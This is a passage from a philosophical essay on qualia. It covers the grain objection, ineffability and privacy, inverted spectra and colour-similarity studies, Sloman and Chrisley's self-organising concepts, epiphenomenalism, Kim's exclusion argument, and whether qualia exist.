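The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a different objection in the 1960s, using a pink ice cube. Every part of the cube, however small, seems to be pink. Yet according to physics, the cube is a collection of colourless particles with gaps between them. Many philosophers have responded by locating the pink in the perceiver's mind instead. But if the mind is the brain, the problem remains, because the brain is also a collection of particles. If all the properties of such a collection consist in the properties and relations of its members, the smooth pink can't be in the brain any more than it can be in the cube. Philosophers call this the *grain* objection because experience seems smooth, while the brain is made of separate particles.

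The usual reply is that a representation of something uniform need not be uniform, just as the state that represents the table's outline need not have four sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* traces this kind of reply to U. T. Place. In 1956, Place used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the idea that people who describe how things look are describing objects on a screen inside them. Someone who has a green after-image is in a state like the one she is normally in when she looks at a green light. That state is not green, so it can be a process in a brain that contains nothing green.

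Sellars's description of the cube may also go beyond what anyone sees. A grey area in a newspaper photograph looks smooth at arm's length because the reader fails to see the gaps between the dots, which become visible under a magnifying glass. When Sellars says that the ice cube looks pink in every part, *however small*, he may be making the inference that Armstrong described, from not perceiving any grain to perceiving that there is none. Clark's point about limited resolution explains why a viewer would perceive no grain.

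The reply does not explain the pink itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory on which the brain contains no colour needs a physical account of colour somewhere else. J. J. C. Smart, who developed Place's view, eventually identified colours with physical properties of surfaces, picked out by the distinctions that normal human perceivers can make. On that account, the cube can be pink although its particles are not. But then nothing is pink in every part, and Sellars's smooth pink exists only as something that people represent.

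A grainy brain could represent something smooth without being smooth itself, just as the sentence "The cube is pink all the way through" describes a uniform colour without being pink or uniform. But reading that sentence is nothing like looking at the cube, so this explanation cannot also explain why the cube looks pink to someone who sees it.

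## Why experience looks indescribable and private

No description of a pink ice cube would show someone who had never seen colours what pink looks like. A larger vocabulary would let a speaker say more exactly which shade she saw, but many people believe that even a separate word for every shade wouldn't tell a listener how it looked to her. They often add that nobody else could ever find out. These are the beliefs in ineffability and privacy from Dennett's list, and limited access might help to explain both.

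### Differences without positions

In an unpublished paper, *Consciousness and Cognition* (1990), Chalmers proposed that colours are hard to describe because the processes behind speech receive only limited information about how we see them. Later stages of vision recode the signals from the cones on three scales: red to green, yellow to blue, and light to dark. A speaker cannot report the wavelengths of the light because that information is lost at the cones. She cannot report the firing rates of her neurons either, because the processes behind speech have no direct access to them. If someone asks her how red and green differ, she can only say that one is red and the other is green.

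*The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) describes a system that, when it perceives a colour, finds itself at a position in a three-dimensional space of possible colours. It can distinguish this position from others but cannot tell how it does so. Chalmers would expect it to say that it just knows, directly, which state it is in, and that its states differ in "quality". A designer could instead deliver the information as hunches, so that the word "red" just came to mind, but Chalmers thinks this would be inefficient because a tennis player, for example, has to react to the ball without waiting for a hunch about it. Chalmers offers this account as an explanation of what people *say* about experience, and denies that it explains experience itself.

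In the 1990 paper, Chalmers also suggests that an experience seems stranger the more heavily the brain recodes the information behind it. Vision preserves shapes well but recodes colours heavily, so colours seem stranger. Hearing provides a counterexample. The brain turns a tiny delay between the ears into a direction, which is a drastic recoding, yet nobody struggles to say that a phone is ringing on the left. The listener can point to the phone, look at it and walk over to it, so she can describe its direction in terms that don't depend on hearing. Similarly, she can both see and feel the corners of a table. But she can perceive colours only by sight, and can describe one only by comparing it with others or naming things that have it. How well an experience connects with the other senses may therefore matter more than how much recoding lies behind it.

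### A program with 256 colours

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Buck Shlegeris tried to build some of these ideas into software. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes the result. A user can tell the program that it has "experienced" a colour or ask it a question. The program stores each colour as a number from 0 to 255. If 20 is red, 21 is a slightly different colour.

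The program answers questions using Z3, a *theorem prover*, which works out what follows from a set of statements. Z3 receives the program's knowledge as axioms. These include the size of the difference between any two remembered colours, but not the numbers themselves or the reason they are missing. Z3 can find that a statement must be true, must be false, or could be either, or that the axioms contradict one another.

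The program can therefore report whether the first colour it saw was the same as the sixth, because it only has to check whether the difference is zero. It can also report whether the first colour was more like the second or the third. But if a user asks whether the fourth colour was 20, it replies that it doesn't know, although the colour's value is stored in its memory. Muehlhauser describes the program as judging that each colour has a definite value that it cannot state, and compares this with Chalmers's account of ineffability.

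When asked whether any two agents see colours the same way, the program replies that this may be true or false. It infers this from the assumption that other agents find the same differences between colours as it does.

The program also rules out agents being wrong about their own experiences, for a reason that comes from Kammerer. He suggests that people have an inborn theory of perception, on which someone has an illusion of a tomato if she is in the state she would be in if she really saw one, but no tomato is there. On this theory, to have an illusion of an *experience* of red, she would have to be in the state she would be in if she really had the experience. But then she would be having it, so it could not be an illusion. In a sample run that Shlegeris published with the code, *A software agent illustrating some features of an illusionist account of consciousness*, the program classifies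 it as possible for an agent to have an illusion of red, and for the program itself to have the illusion that Buck is experiencing a colour, but impossible for Buck to have an illusion of experiencing red.

The program shows that a reasoner without access to certain information can treat its states as having definite qualities that it cannot describe. It does not show that a system would arrive at this view by itself, since Shlegeris wrote the axioms. The program also does not make the mistake described in premise 4, because "I don't know" is the right answer for a reasoner that has only the differences. Shlegeris explains that the logic could not directly express Armstrong's slide from not perceiving something to perceiving that it is absent. It also could not represent a belief that someone holds by default and gives up after hearing an argument. Shlegeris thinks most people hold this kind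 of belief about colours, casually assuming that everyone sees the same ones until somebody describes the alternative.

Muehlhauser does not think the program gives a compelling answer to critics who complain that functionalist theories of consciousness lack detail. Nor does he think it comes close to deserving moral concern. He had guessed that coding a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about the quality of the proposal in perhaps a fifth of cases, but he lowered this estimate after trying a few. Much of the effort went into making the theorem prover work. He also concluded that an explanation of ten such mechanisms would be too long for many people to read, and the two did not plan to continue.

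### Reversing the scale

The program cannot rule out an *inverted spectrum*. In the version that goes back to Locke, a ripe tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa, but both learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so they never discover the difference.

In the program, we can invert the colours by replacing every number x with 255 − x. For any two colours x and y, the new difference is

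|(255 − x) − (255 − y)| = |y − x| = |x − y|.

Suppose that Bob's memory stores a tomato as 20, an orange as 60 and a lime as 150, while Jane's stores them as 235, 195 and 105. For both of them, the tomato and the orange are 40 apart, the orange and the lime are 90 apart, and the tomato and the lime are 130 apart. A reasoner that has access only to these differences will give the same answers for Bob and Jane.

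The program also treats its numbers as a circle on which 255 and 0 are neighbours, so the distance between two colours is the smaller of |x − y| and 256 − |x − y|. Reversing the scale preserves these distances, and so does rotating the circle, which means adding the same amount to every colour's number and wrapping from 255 to 0. The circle has 256 positions, including the original, and each can be used with or without a reversal, which gives 512 arrangements that the reasoner cannot tell apart.

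Ten colours chosen at random take up 80 bits of memory. The distances between them normally determine all but nine of those bits, which are the nine needed to pick out one arrangement from 512. The program could therefore communicate most of what it has stored about its colours. But showing it more colours would never determine the last nine bits, because every new colour would fit all 512 arrangements equally well. This limit is closer to the traditional idea of ineffability than a shortage of words is, because a larger vocabulary wouldn't help.

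Philosophers use inverted spectra to argue against functionalism. If two people could function in the same way while seeing colours reversed, a description of how they functioned would leave out how things looked to them. Harman replies that if a strawberry looks different in colour to two people whose perception is working normally, they must have different beliefs about its colour, so they do not function in the same way. Chrisley and Sloman point out that this will not satisfy the critics, who are imagining two people with the same beliefs. The case of Bob and Jane suggests another reply. Their answers are identical, so the inversion cannot be detected from them, but a functional description that included the program's stored numbers would record a difference between the two.

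### A lopsided colour space

The difference between Bob and Jane goes undetected because their colours are evenly arranged. Suppose instead that there were only three colour qualities, at positions 0, 10 and 30. To Alice, a tomato has the quality at 0, an orange the one at 10 and a lime the one at 30, so the orange looks more like the tomato. Fred has the same three qualities, but with the tomato and the lime swapped. For him, the orange is 20 away from the tomato and only 10 from the lime. If Alice asks him which fruit the orange resembles more, they will disagree. An inversion can stay hidden from such questions only if it preserves every distance, so the space must have a symmetry that matches the inversion.

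Human colour space does not seem to be symmetrical. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* concludes that no inversion of the hues would be undetectable. Exchanging red with green would turn a warm colour into a cool one. Exchanging red with yellow and green with blue would keep warm colours warm and cool colours cool, but the paper argues that a further asymmetry rules out this inversion too. Lightness also complicates an inversion. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest red or blue, and a dark enough orange looks brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue.

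Some of these asymmetries are better evidence than others. Someone to whom fire had always looked green might call that colour "warm" just because fire has it. Lightness is harder to explain away by association, because people can compare the lightness of two patches without thinking about what usually has those colours.

Two studies compared colour spaces without assuming in advance which colours corresponded. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Participants rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged the ratings within each group to produce a table of differences, much like the information Z3 receives.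 An algorithm then looked for the best match between two tables using only the pattern of differences, so it could have matched one group's reds with the other group's greens if that had fitted best.

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita et al., 2025) reports that colour structures from people with typical vision align without labels. It also suggests that colour-blind people's experiences of colour have a different structure. This agrees with the 2024 study, in which the colour-blind group's ratings correlated relatively weakly with those of the typical group.

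The successful matches are indirect evidence of asymmetry. If exchanging red and green preserved all the differences, an inverted match would fit as well as the correct one, so the algorithm could not reliably select the correct match. But the asymmetry might come partly from the choice of colours. A set with more greens than reds would be asymmetric even if the colour space it came from were symmetric. Averaging the ratings could also hide a few people with unusual colour experience.

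In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects that people's colour experiences might share a structure without being the same. He notes that language models can produce a matching structure, but it does not follow that they have conscious colour experiences. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 received the colours as numerical codes, and 91.4 per cent of them matched those of people with typical vision.

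*The scrambling theorem* offers a proof that colours could be inverted, or scrambled in any one-to-one way, whether or not colour space is symmetrical. Fred's experience of an orange is closer in quality to his experience of a lime than to his experience of a tomato, but the process that produces his judgements could compensate for the inversion and lead him to say that the orange looks more like the tomato. He would then agree with Alice about everything but be permanently wrong about which of his own experiences were alike. A functionalist will deny that this is a real possibility, because if all the relations between Fred's experiences and his judgements are the same as Alice's, nothing is left to count as an inversion. Asymmetry therefore makes inversions detectable only if people can generally tell which of their experiences are alike.

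According to *Explaining Colour Phenomenology*, Levine argued in 1991 that asymmetries among the colours do not close the explanatory gap. They might show that no other arrangement of the colours would fit a person's judgements, but we could still ask why green looks the way it does.

### Concepts that a system makes for itself

In the 2017 program, the question of whether Bob and Jane see the same colours has an answer. Neither of them can find it out, but a programmer could by looking up the numbers. Sloman and Chrisley argue, more radically, that when people think about their qualia using certain concepts, it makes no sense to ask whether two people's qualia are the same.

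Their argument starts with how a system might form concepts of its own states. Suppose a machine's meta-management layer receives readings from its visual system, each a pair of numbers, with no information about what they mean. The machine begins with ten categories, each centred on an arbitrary pair of numbers. Whenever a reading arrives, the machine finds the nearest centre and moves it a tenth of the way towards the reading. If the centre is at (4, 4) and the reading is (6, 2), the centre moves to (4.2, 3.8). After thousands of readings, the centres settle where readings are common, and the machine can recognise, for example, that it is in a category 7 state again.

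This is a simple *self-organising classifier*, and category 7 is what Sloman and Chrisley call an *architecture-driven* concept. The machine formed it by sorting its own states, without any theory of its design. An engineer with such a theory might describe the same state as a high red-green signal and a near-zero yellow-blue signal. That description uses *architecture-based* concepts, which anyone who understands the design can apply to any machine of the same kind.

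Chrisley and Sloman argue from the first kind of concept to privacy roughly as follows:

1. Category 7 has meaning for machine A only through its place among A's other categories.
2. Those categories come entirely from the history of A's own sorting process.
3. A's internal monitors, which apply the categories, can classify A's states but not those of another machine, B.
4. So A cannot meaningfully ask whether B is in a category 7 state. It can ask only whether B is in a state that is related to B's categories as this one is related to A's.
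5. It will therefore probably seem to A that its experiences have private and indescribable properties.

The argument applies even if B has the same design and history and has formed identical categories. Chrisley and Sloman say that such concepts have *causal indexicality*, a term from the philosopher John Campbell. An ordinary indexical is a word like "here", which picks out different places depending on who uses it. Similarly, whether a cup is "within reach" depends on who is reaching for it. A public colour word like "red", however, can mean the same to two speakers because both can use it for the tomato in front of them.

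Chrisley and Sloman agree with traditional believers in qualia that some concepts of qualia are private and some thoughts about them ineffable, but they deny that qualia themselves are private or ineffable. On their account, qualia are states of a virtual machine. A scientist with the right theory and instruments could identify these states in anyone.

The last step needs more support. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, yet nobody concludes that places are private. One likely reason is that people can also identify places with maps and addresses. Most people have no comparable way to identify the state they are in when they look at a tomato, so they may mistake a limit of their concepts for a fact about the state. If so, learning a good theory of perception should make qualia seem less private, much as a map helps a child understand that her "here" is someone else's "over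 there".

It is also unclear how many human concepts are purely architecture-driven. The argument excludes any concept that people define even partly by outside causes, and children learn "looks red" from adults who are looking at the same tomatoes. The argument applies best to the concept someone uses when she says she means *this*, the way the tomato looks to her, rather than its colour.

### Comparing duplicates

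The idea that it makes no sense to compare different people's experiences is older than Sloman and Chrisley's theory. The philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Robert Stalnaker call it the *Frege–Schlick view*, after Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick. Speaks (2009) explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character* that people who hold this view can accept that experiences have felt qualities. They deny only that one person's can be compared with another's. Shoemaker argued that such comparisons have definite answers, but Stalnaker disputes his argument, according to Lycan (2007).

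Exact duplicates are the hardest case for the view. Suppose two women who are identical atom for atom look at identical tomatoes. It seems obvious that the tomatoes look the same to both. Mandik used duplicates to criticise William Lycan's similar theory, on which thoughts about one's own experience are indexical. Mandik argued that each duplicate could know what it is like to be the other, and that any theory on which their experiences differ merely because they are two people must be wrong.

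Chrisley and Sloman accept the consequence that Mandik rejects. They say that in one sense even physical duplicates do not know what it is like to be each other, and the idea of two people having the same experiences is incoherent. In another sense, the duplicates can be compared because they are in the same virtual machine state.

This reply defends the privacy of the concepts, but not the broader claim that comparing qualia is incoherent. Each woman can use "I" only for herself, yet a doctor can ask whether they have the same temperature. Likewise, each woman may have a concept that she can apply only to her own states, but their states can still be alike. If qualia are virtual machine states, as Chrisley and Sloman propose, the two women, being duplicates, have the same qualia.

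Sloman and Chrisley's own analogy supports this weaker conclusion. They compare the question to asking whether two places in different moving frames of reference are the same. If a passenger on a train puts her cup back on the same spot on the table after an hour, it is in the same place relative to the table but perhaps a hundred kilometres away relative to the track. The question of whether it is in the same place has an answer only once somebody chooses a frame. With exact duplicates, any reasonable standard of comparison gives the same result.

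With other pairs, the result can depend on the standard of comparison. Bob's memory stores the tomato as 20, which in eight binary digits is 00010100. Jane's stores it as 235, or 11101011, which has a 1 wherever Bob's number has a 0 and vice versa. Suppose Bob's computer represents 1 by a high voltage and Jane's represents 1 by a low one. Their numbers are inverted, but the voltages in their memories are the same. Someone who asks whether the tomato looks the same to both needs to say whether to compare numbers, voltages or something else. A traditional believer in qualia will say that there is a further fact whichever standard we choose, but on Sloman and Chrisley's view there isn't.

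Connecting two people's brains might not show whether their experiences match, either. Dennett imagines a cable that carries one person's visual experience to another person, who then sees the sky as yellow. When a technician reverses the plug, the sky looks blue, but nothing about the cable shows which way the plug should go. If the two brains were exact duplicates, the technician could connect each neuron to its counterpart. But a person with typical colour vision and one with red-green colour blindness don't have a complete set of matching neurons, and their colour structures appear to differ. There may be no definite answer to whether a particular green looks the same to both of them, even for a scientist who knows everything about their brains.

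## Why experience looks causally inert

Someone who burns her hand on a pan is unlikely to think that the pain had nothing to do with her pulling it away. Yet epiphenomenalists hold that the felt quality of pain never moves a muscle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), T. H. Huxley, who defended the view in 1874, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to pull the train. Limited access to our own minds might explain why this conclusion attracts people, but it is easy to confuse three different claims:

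- Qualia have no physical effects.
- Introspection does not show what effects qualia have.
- A physical explanation of behaviour seems complete without qualia.

Only the first claim is epiphenomenalism. The second could be true even if qualia had many effects, since a person might be unaware of them. The third could be true even if qualia were physical causes, because an explanation can include a cause without using its familiar name. A chemist can explain in terms of molecules how a stain came out of a shirt without using the word "soap", even though soap removed it. But together the second and third claims can make the first tempting. If someone examines the look of red and finds no effects, then learns that neurons account for everything she does, she may well suspect that the look does nothing.

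### Jackson's case for qualia without effects

Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, argued first that qualia are not physical and then that nothing prevents them from being inert. The first argument is about Mary, a brilliant scientist who must study the world from a black-and-white room. She learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads people to say "The sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees colours, it seems obvious that she learns something new. If so, the physical facts were not all the facts.

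Before she leaves, Mary can explain everything that people do and say about colours, so her case also illustrates the third claim. Reaching epiphenomenalism from there requires the further premise that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient *physical* cause. A non-physical quality could then have an effect of its own only by breaking a physical law. Jackson's conclusion was more cautious than the word "epiphenomenal" suggests, since he defended only the possibility that qualia make no difference to the physical world and allowed that they might affect other mental states.

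Jackson answered the objection that pain obviously makes people avoid things by arguing that any apparent cause can turn out not to be one. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back, but the image of the fist does not move the image of the head, because the projector and the film produce both. Similarly, one event in the brain might produce both the pain and the withdrawal. The example shows that a regular sequence can mislead us about causes, but it does not show that pain is such a case. We have independent evidence that the projector produces both images, whereas the reason for treating pain as a mere side effect depends on the disputed claim that its felt quality is not physical.

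A second objection is that evolution would not have produced qualia if they did nothing. Jackson replied that they might be by-products of useful brain processes. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the weight comes with the warmth that keeps the bear alive.

William James had raised a harder version of this objection. If pleasure and pain have no effects, it is puzzling that burns hurt and food is pleasant, since the reverse would have served our ancestors equally well. Epiphenomenalists can reply that "pleasure" means whatever feeling accompanies activity in the brain's reward system, and that evolution selected the activity. This definition guarantees that pleasure goes with what the brain treats as rewarding, but an opponent can still ask why reward-system activity should feel good.

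Jackson also considered how we could know that other people have qualia if qualia do not affect behaviour. In his example, someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won has good evidence that *The Telegraph* reported the same result, although neither newspaper copied the other. The reader infers from the first report that Spurs won, and from the win that the second newspaper reported it too. We could similarly reason from a person's cry to an event in her brain, and from that event to her pain.

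Jackson later rejected the argument about Mary. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that someone with enough physical information about our world could in principle deduce the redness of red, although it certainly seems that they couldn't. Anyone who agrees loses Jackson's original reason for thinking that qualia are non-physical, and with it the main reason for thinking that they are inert.

### A state whose effects go unrecorded

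A hypothetical machine can illustrate how a state might seem inert when it isn't. Heat on the machine's arm puts the machine into an internal state, q, which makes the arm withdraw. A self-monitor records whether q is present but nothing else about it. A separate sensor records the arm's movements.

When the arm touches a hot plate, the records show that q was present and that the arm withdrew, but not that q made it withdraw. The machine can therefore imagine the arm withdrawing without q, and nothing in its monitor's reports about q rules this out. But if an engineer resets q while the plate is still hot, the arm stays where it is.

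Now compare a second machine, in which heat produces q and separately moves the arm:

| Situation | If q causes withdrawal | If heat causes q and withdrawal separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hot plate | Arm withdraws | Arm withdraws |
| Cool plate | Arm stays | Arm stays |
| Hot plate, engineer removes q | Arm stays | Arm withdraws |
| Cool plate, engineer adds q | Arm withdraws | Arm stays |

The two machines behave identically until the engineer interferes, so neither could find out which kind it was just by observing itself. The same difficulty arises with a barometer, whose needle regularly falls before a storm. Only someone who understood the weather, or who tried pushing the needle down, would know that the fall does not cause the storm.

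The monitor's failure to record any effect of q is therefore no evidence that q has none. The monitor would record no effect in either machine, so the factor for the strength of the evidence in the formula given at the start is exactly 1. In both machines, q also has at least one effect, the monitor's record of it, so a machine that concluded from that record that q had no effects would be wrong.

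An epiphenomenalist can accept all this. She will say that q corresponds to a brain state, that the brain state produces a separate quale, and that resetting q removes both. No engineer could test this by removing the quale and leaving q in place. The example therefore shows that the second claim does not support the first, but it does not refute the first.

### McDermott's robot

The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* (2001), gives a different reason why a system might omit part of its own causal history from its picture of itself. In his example, a robot is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. It predicts events by running a model of its surroundings, in which the symbol R stands for the robot. The model predicts that the bomb will explode and, since the robot has no plans to move, that R will be destroyed. This prediction activates a standing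 order to avoid damage, so the robot looks for a way to escape and rolls out of the room.

Every step has a cause, but the robot cannot model the whole chain, because one step is the model's own prediction. To include that step, the model would have to contain a complete model of itself. The robot might try to simulate R on a faster processor, but the simulation would eventually reach the point where R looks for a faster processor. The robot can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it stays and survive if it leaves. McDermott infers that the robot must mark R as exempt from causal laws when it predicts its own actions.

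This may go too far. A student solving an equation leaves *x* open until she has finished, without believing that *x* has no definite value. The robot could likewise leave its next action open without believing that the action would have no cause. McDermott accepts that the robot might believe everything it does has a cause. But it could not use that belief to decide what to do, because it would need reasons to decide.

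Those reasons have to stop somewhere. McDermott imagines a second robot searching a burning building for a baby. When another machine asks why the robot is taking one corridor rather than another, it answers that there is less fire that way. When asked why it does not want to be destroyed, it has no answer. Its designers caused it to have that preference, but that is not its reason for having it. McDermott argues that a creature that could question the value of everything would never act.

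The robot's dislike of heat works in the same way. Its sensors report extreme heat and give it the goal of leaving, but it may stay because the baby matters more. Even then, the report keeps drawing its attention, and the robot still classifies the heat as something to avoid. Its dislike does not depend on any further bad consequence of the heat. McDermott calls this "something like a quale of unpleasantness", but adds that unpleasantness is at most one dimension of an experience.

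*Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* (Stenberg, 2005) explains that in McDermott's theory, both qualia and free will result from limits on how a system can model itself. Together, these limits could make the unpleasantness of heat seem less powerful than it is. In the robot's model of itself, the heat is a reason to leave, but leaving is an open decision. The model therefore contains no law connecting the two, although the robot's circuits do connect them. After staying in the fire for a while, the robot might conclude that the unpleasantness had never *made* it do anything.

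But the model mainly hides the causes of the robot's decisions, not their effects, since the robot uses it to work out what will happen if R rolls away. Epiphenomenalism is almost the opposite view, that experiences have causes but no effects. One of McDermott's examples suggests that people overestimate how much they consciously control. As he got better at a computer game, the worm he was steering through a maze seemed to slow down and give him plenty of time to react. Then something unexpected would happen, and the worm would crash before he could think. McDermott concludes that he had never consciously controlled the worm, and that his self-model had merely attributed its movements to his decisions.

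### States that never affect behaviour

Sloman and Chrisley's theory allows for states that never affect outward behaviour. Suppose a computer with no screen is playing chess against itself. The loss of a queen leads one side to defend and the other to attack, but nobody watching the computer would know a game was in progress. Other states affect behaviour only in circumstances that may never arise. A cell in a household budget that displays a warning if spending exceeds income might do nothing visible for years.

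A mental state could therefore have many effects inside a mind and none on behaviour, so a complete record of what a person did would not reveal everything going on in her mind. But the qualia that people discuss must have some effects. A person could not notice a state that had no effect even on the processes that monitor her mind, so on Sloman and Chrisley's account, such a state could not be a quale she had ever observed.

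Sloman and Chrisley argue that states of a virtual machine can be causes, not just the circuits that run it. In the household budget, a higher rent causes a higher total, which would not have risen if the rent had stayed the same. If qualia are states of a virtual machine, they can be causes in the same way.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued over many years that higher-level causes of this kind are hard to defend. His *exclusion argument* runs roughly as follows:

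1. Different physical states can realise the same mental state, so mental properties are not identical to physical ones.
2. The physical properties of a person's neurons are enough to produce her later neural states, and therefore her behaviour.
3. Behaviour does not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So mental properties have nothing left to do.

An event sometimes has two sufficient causes. Julius Caesar, for example, probably received more than one stab wound that would have killed him on its own. But it would be strange if everything people did had two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental.

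The argument doesn't assume that anything is non-physical, so it threatens Sloman and Chrisley's theory as much as dualism. It also seems to prove too much. The voltages in a computer are enough to produce its later voltages, so by similar reasoning the rent entered into the computer would have no effect on the total it calculates.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober replied in 2007 that the argument requires an impossible test. Mice with long-tailed parents tend to have long tails because of their parents' genes, not their parents' tails. Scientists can show this by cutting the parents' tails, which leaves their genes unchanged and has no effect on the offspring. But it is impossible to remove a belief while keeping the neural state that realises it, so it makes no sense to ask what the belief adds to the neural state's effects. This reply removes a reason for calling beliefs inert but,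 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, gives no positive reason to think they have effects.

Sydney Shoemaker offered such a reason. A computer can store a rent of 900 in many places. Each pattern of voltages has some causal powers that the others lack, such as warming a particular spot on the chip, but they can all produce the right total. On Shoemaker's view, the rent has only the powers that matter for producing the total. Those powers are among the powers of the voltages, so the rent doesn't compete with the voltages as a cause, and it is a better candidate for the cause of the total than any particular pattern. Kim objected that this assumes higher-level states have causal powers, which is the point in dispute.

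Other philosophers distinguish between kinds of causation. Pain might cause withdrawal in the sense that it makes a difference to whether the hand moves, even if only neurons physically produce the movement. Epiphenomenalists can accept this and insist that their claim was only about what physically produces the movement.

These replies work best for states like beliefs, which can plausibly be defined by what they do. They also apply to qualia as Sloman and Chrisley define them. Kim recognised that the felt qualities of pains, tastes and smells are harder for functionalists to deal with. Even if some neural states are necessarily painful, we cannot see why, so mentioning the painfulness adds nothing to our understanding of the behaviour that follows. But this point supports only the third claim, about explanation.

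### Talking about inert experiences

If qualia have no physical effects, the painfulness of someone's pain does not contribute to her saying "I am in terrible pain". Qualia also did not contribute to anything philosophers have written about them, including Jackson's paper. Critics call epiphenomenalism *self-stultifying* because it seems to imply that nobody could have grounds for believing it.

Chalmers calls a closely related difficulty the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*. It arises from four claims, all of which he thinks are probably true:

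1. The physical world is causally closed, so physical causes are enough to explain physical events.
2. The physical facts logically guarantee the facts about what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically guarantee the facts about consciousness itself.
4. We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that science could explain people's judgements about consciousness in physical terms. According to the third, that explanation would not include or imply the existence of consciousness. Yet when people know a fact, that fact usually helps explain why they believe it. For example, people believe in stars partly because stars exist. If consciousness does not help explain people's belief that they are conscious, it is hard to see how that belief could be knowledge.

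Chalmers is content to explain why a person withdraws a burnt hand by the functional side of pain, which detects damage and directs movement, without mentioning how pain feels. He finds it much more troubling to leave the feeling out of an explanation of why people talk about the feeling. He accepts that his view implies at least a weak form of epiphenomenalism, but he does not call himself an epiphenomenalist because he thinks the causal role of experience is still an open question.

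Chalmers denies that knowledge of experience depends on a causal connection. He holds that people are directly *acquainted* with their experiences, and that this acquaintance justifies their beliefs about them. An experience can be part of the belief about it. A physical duplicate who had no experiences would say the same words but would lack that part of the belief and the justification that comes with it. This account preserves the woman's knowledge of her pain, but she would still have said the same words without feeling it. Chalmers accepts this consequence, which he considers counterintuitive but not fatal to his view.

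The philosopher William Robinson defends epiphenomenalism differently. Even if pain did cause the brain event that leads to the woman's report, he argues, nothing about that event would show how it came about. The event would carry information about her pain because it would not have happened unless she had been in pain. But this would also be true if one earlier brain event caused both the pain and the report. Similarly, a sailor can learn about a storm from a falling barometer even though the storm did not cause it to fall.

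Sailors trust barometers, however, because people have compared them with the weather. Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that epiphenomenalists cannot make the equivalent comparison. They say that laws connect brain events with qualia, but their evidence for these laws would have to include memories of past qualia. If qualia have no effects, those memories could be the same even if the qualia had been different or absent. Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like asking people to prove they are not brains in vats. Few philosophers think we must prove that before we can know about tables and chairs. *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) tries to shift the burden of proof back onto Robinson.

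Sloman and Chrisley avoid the problem by rejecting Chalmers's third claim. On their account, a perceptual state affects the monitoring layer, which affects what the person says, so her talk about qualia is partly an effect of her qualia. Chalmers would reply that this account addresses the functions that accompany experience rather than experience itself.

### Does experience look inert?

All these explanations rest on the assumption that experience looks inert, but pain does not look inert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the obviousness of pain's effects may have persuaded more people to reject epiphenomenalism than any other argument. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik, 2006) quotes David Lewis on a "dualism of the common man", on which experiences are non-physical but cause both physical and non-physical effects. Lewis was describing what he took to be ordinary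 opinion, not the results of a survey, but if he was right, people can find experience non-physical without finding it inert.

Chalmers even uses hidden mechanisms to explain why pain seems to have effects. People are much more directly aware of their experiences and behaviour than of their brain states, so when they notice that one regularly follows the other, they infer that one causes the other. If the machine with the state q learned from regularities, it would probably also conclude that q caused withdrawal, because its records show the arm withdrawing whenever q is present, even though its monitor never shows q moving the arm. Premise 4, the tendency to assume that whatever introspection does not show is absent, would have to outweigh this evidence, and in everyday life it apparently does not.

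People may even credit their experiences with effects those experiences do not have. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels the pain, but she may well say afterwards that she moved because it hurt. In an experiment from the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked participants to move whenever they felt the urge and to note the time of the urge on a clock. A brain signal associated with the movement began about 350 milliseconds before the time they reported. These results do not show that conscious urges do nothing, and Libet thought that people might still be able to veto the movement. But if people mistakenly believe that such urges start their movements, introspection makes the urges seem more powerful than they are.

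The argument about qualia fits colours better than pain. Nothing in the red look of a ripe tomato shows why it, rather than the green look of grass, should lead someone to pick the tomato, so it is easy to imagine another quality doing the same job. It is much harder to imagine the feeling of a burn making people want another burn. Even if a different colour quality would have worked equally well, the one people experience could still affect what they do. To conclude that it does nothing, most people would also need to believe that physical causes already explain everything they do, which they cannot learn by introspection.

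## Do qualia exist if they are not as they seem?

Some philosophers accept that limited introspection explains why experience seems simple, indescribable, private and, to some people, causally inert, and that experience is none of these things. They still disagree about whether qualia exist. Some conclude that qualia exist but people were wrong about what they are like, while others conclude that there are no qualia.

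### A missing premise

Chrisley and Sloman trace the disagreement to a step that opponents of qualia rarely state or defend:

- NP: Nothing has all the properties that believers in qualia take to be essential to them.
- NE: Qualia do not exist.

Dennett's 1988 argument can be read as taking this step, with ineffability, intrinsicness, privacy and immediacy as the essential properties. But NE follows from NP only if nothing could be a quale without having all four properties. A similar premise failed for atoms and held for witches. Nineteenth-century chemists thought that atoms had no parts, yet people went on believing in atoms after physicists found the parts. People stopped believing in witches when they stopped believing that anyone could raise storms with the devil's help, even though the women accused of witchcraft had existed.

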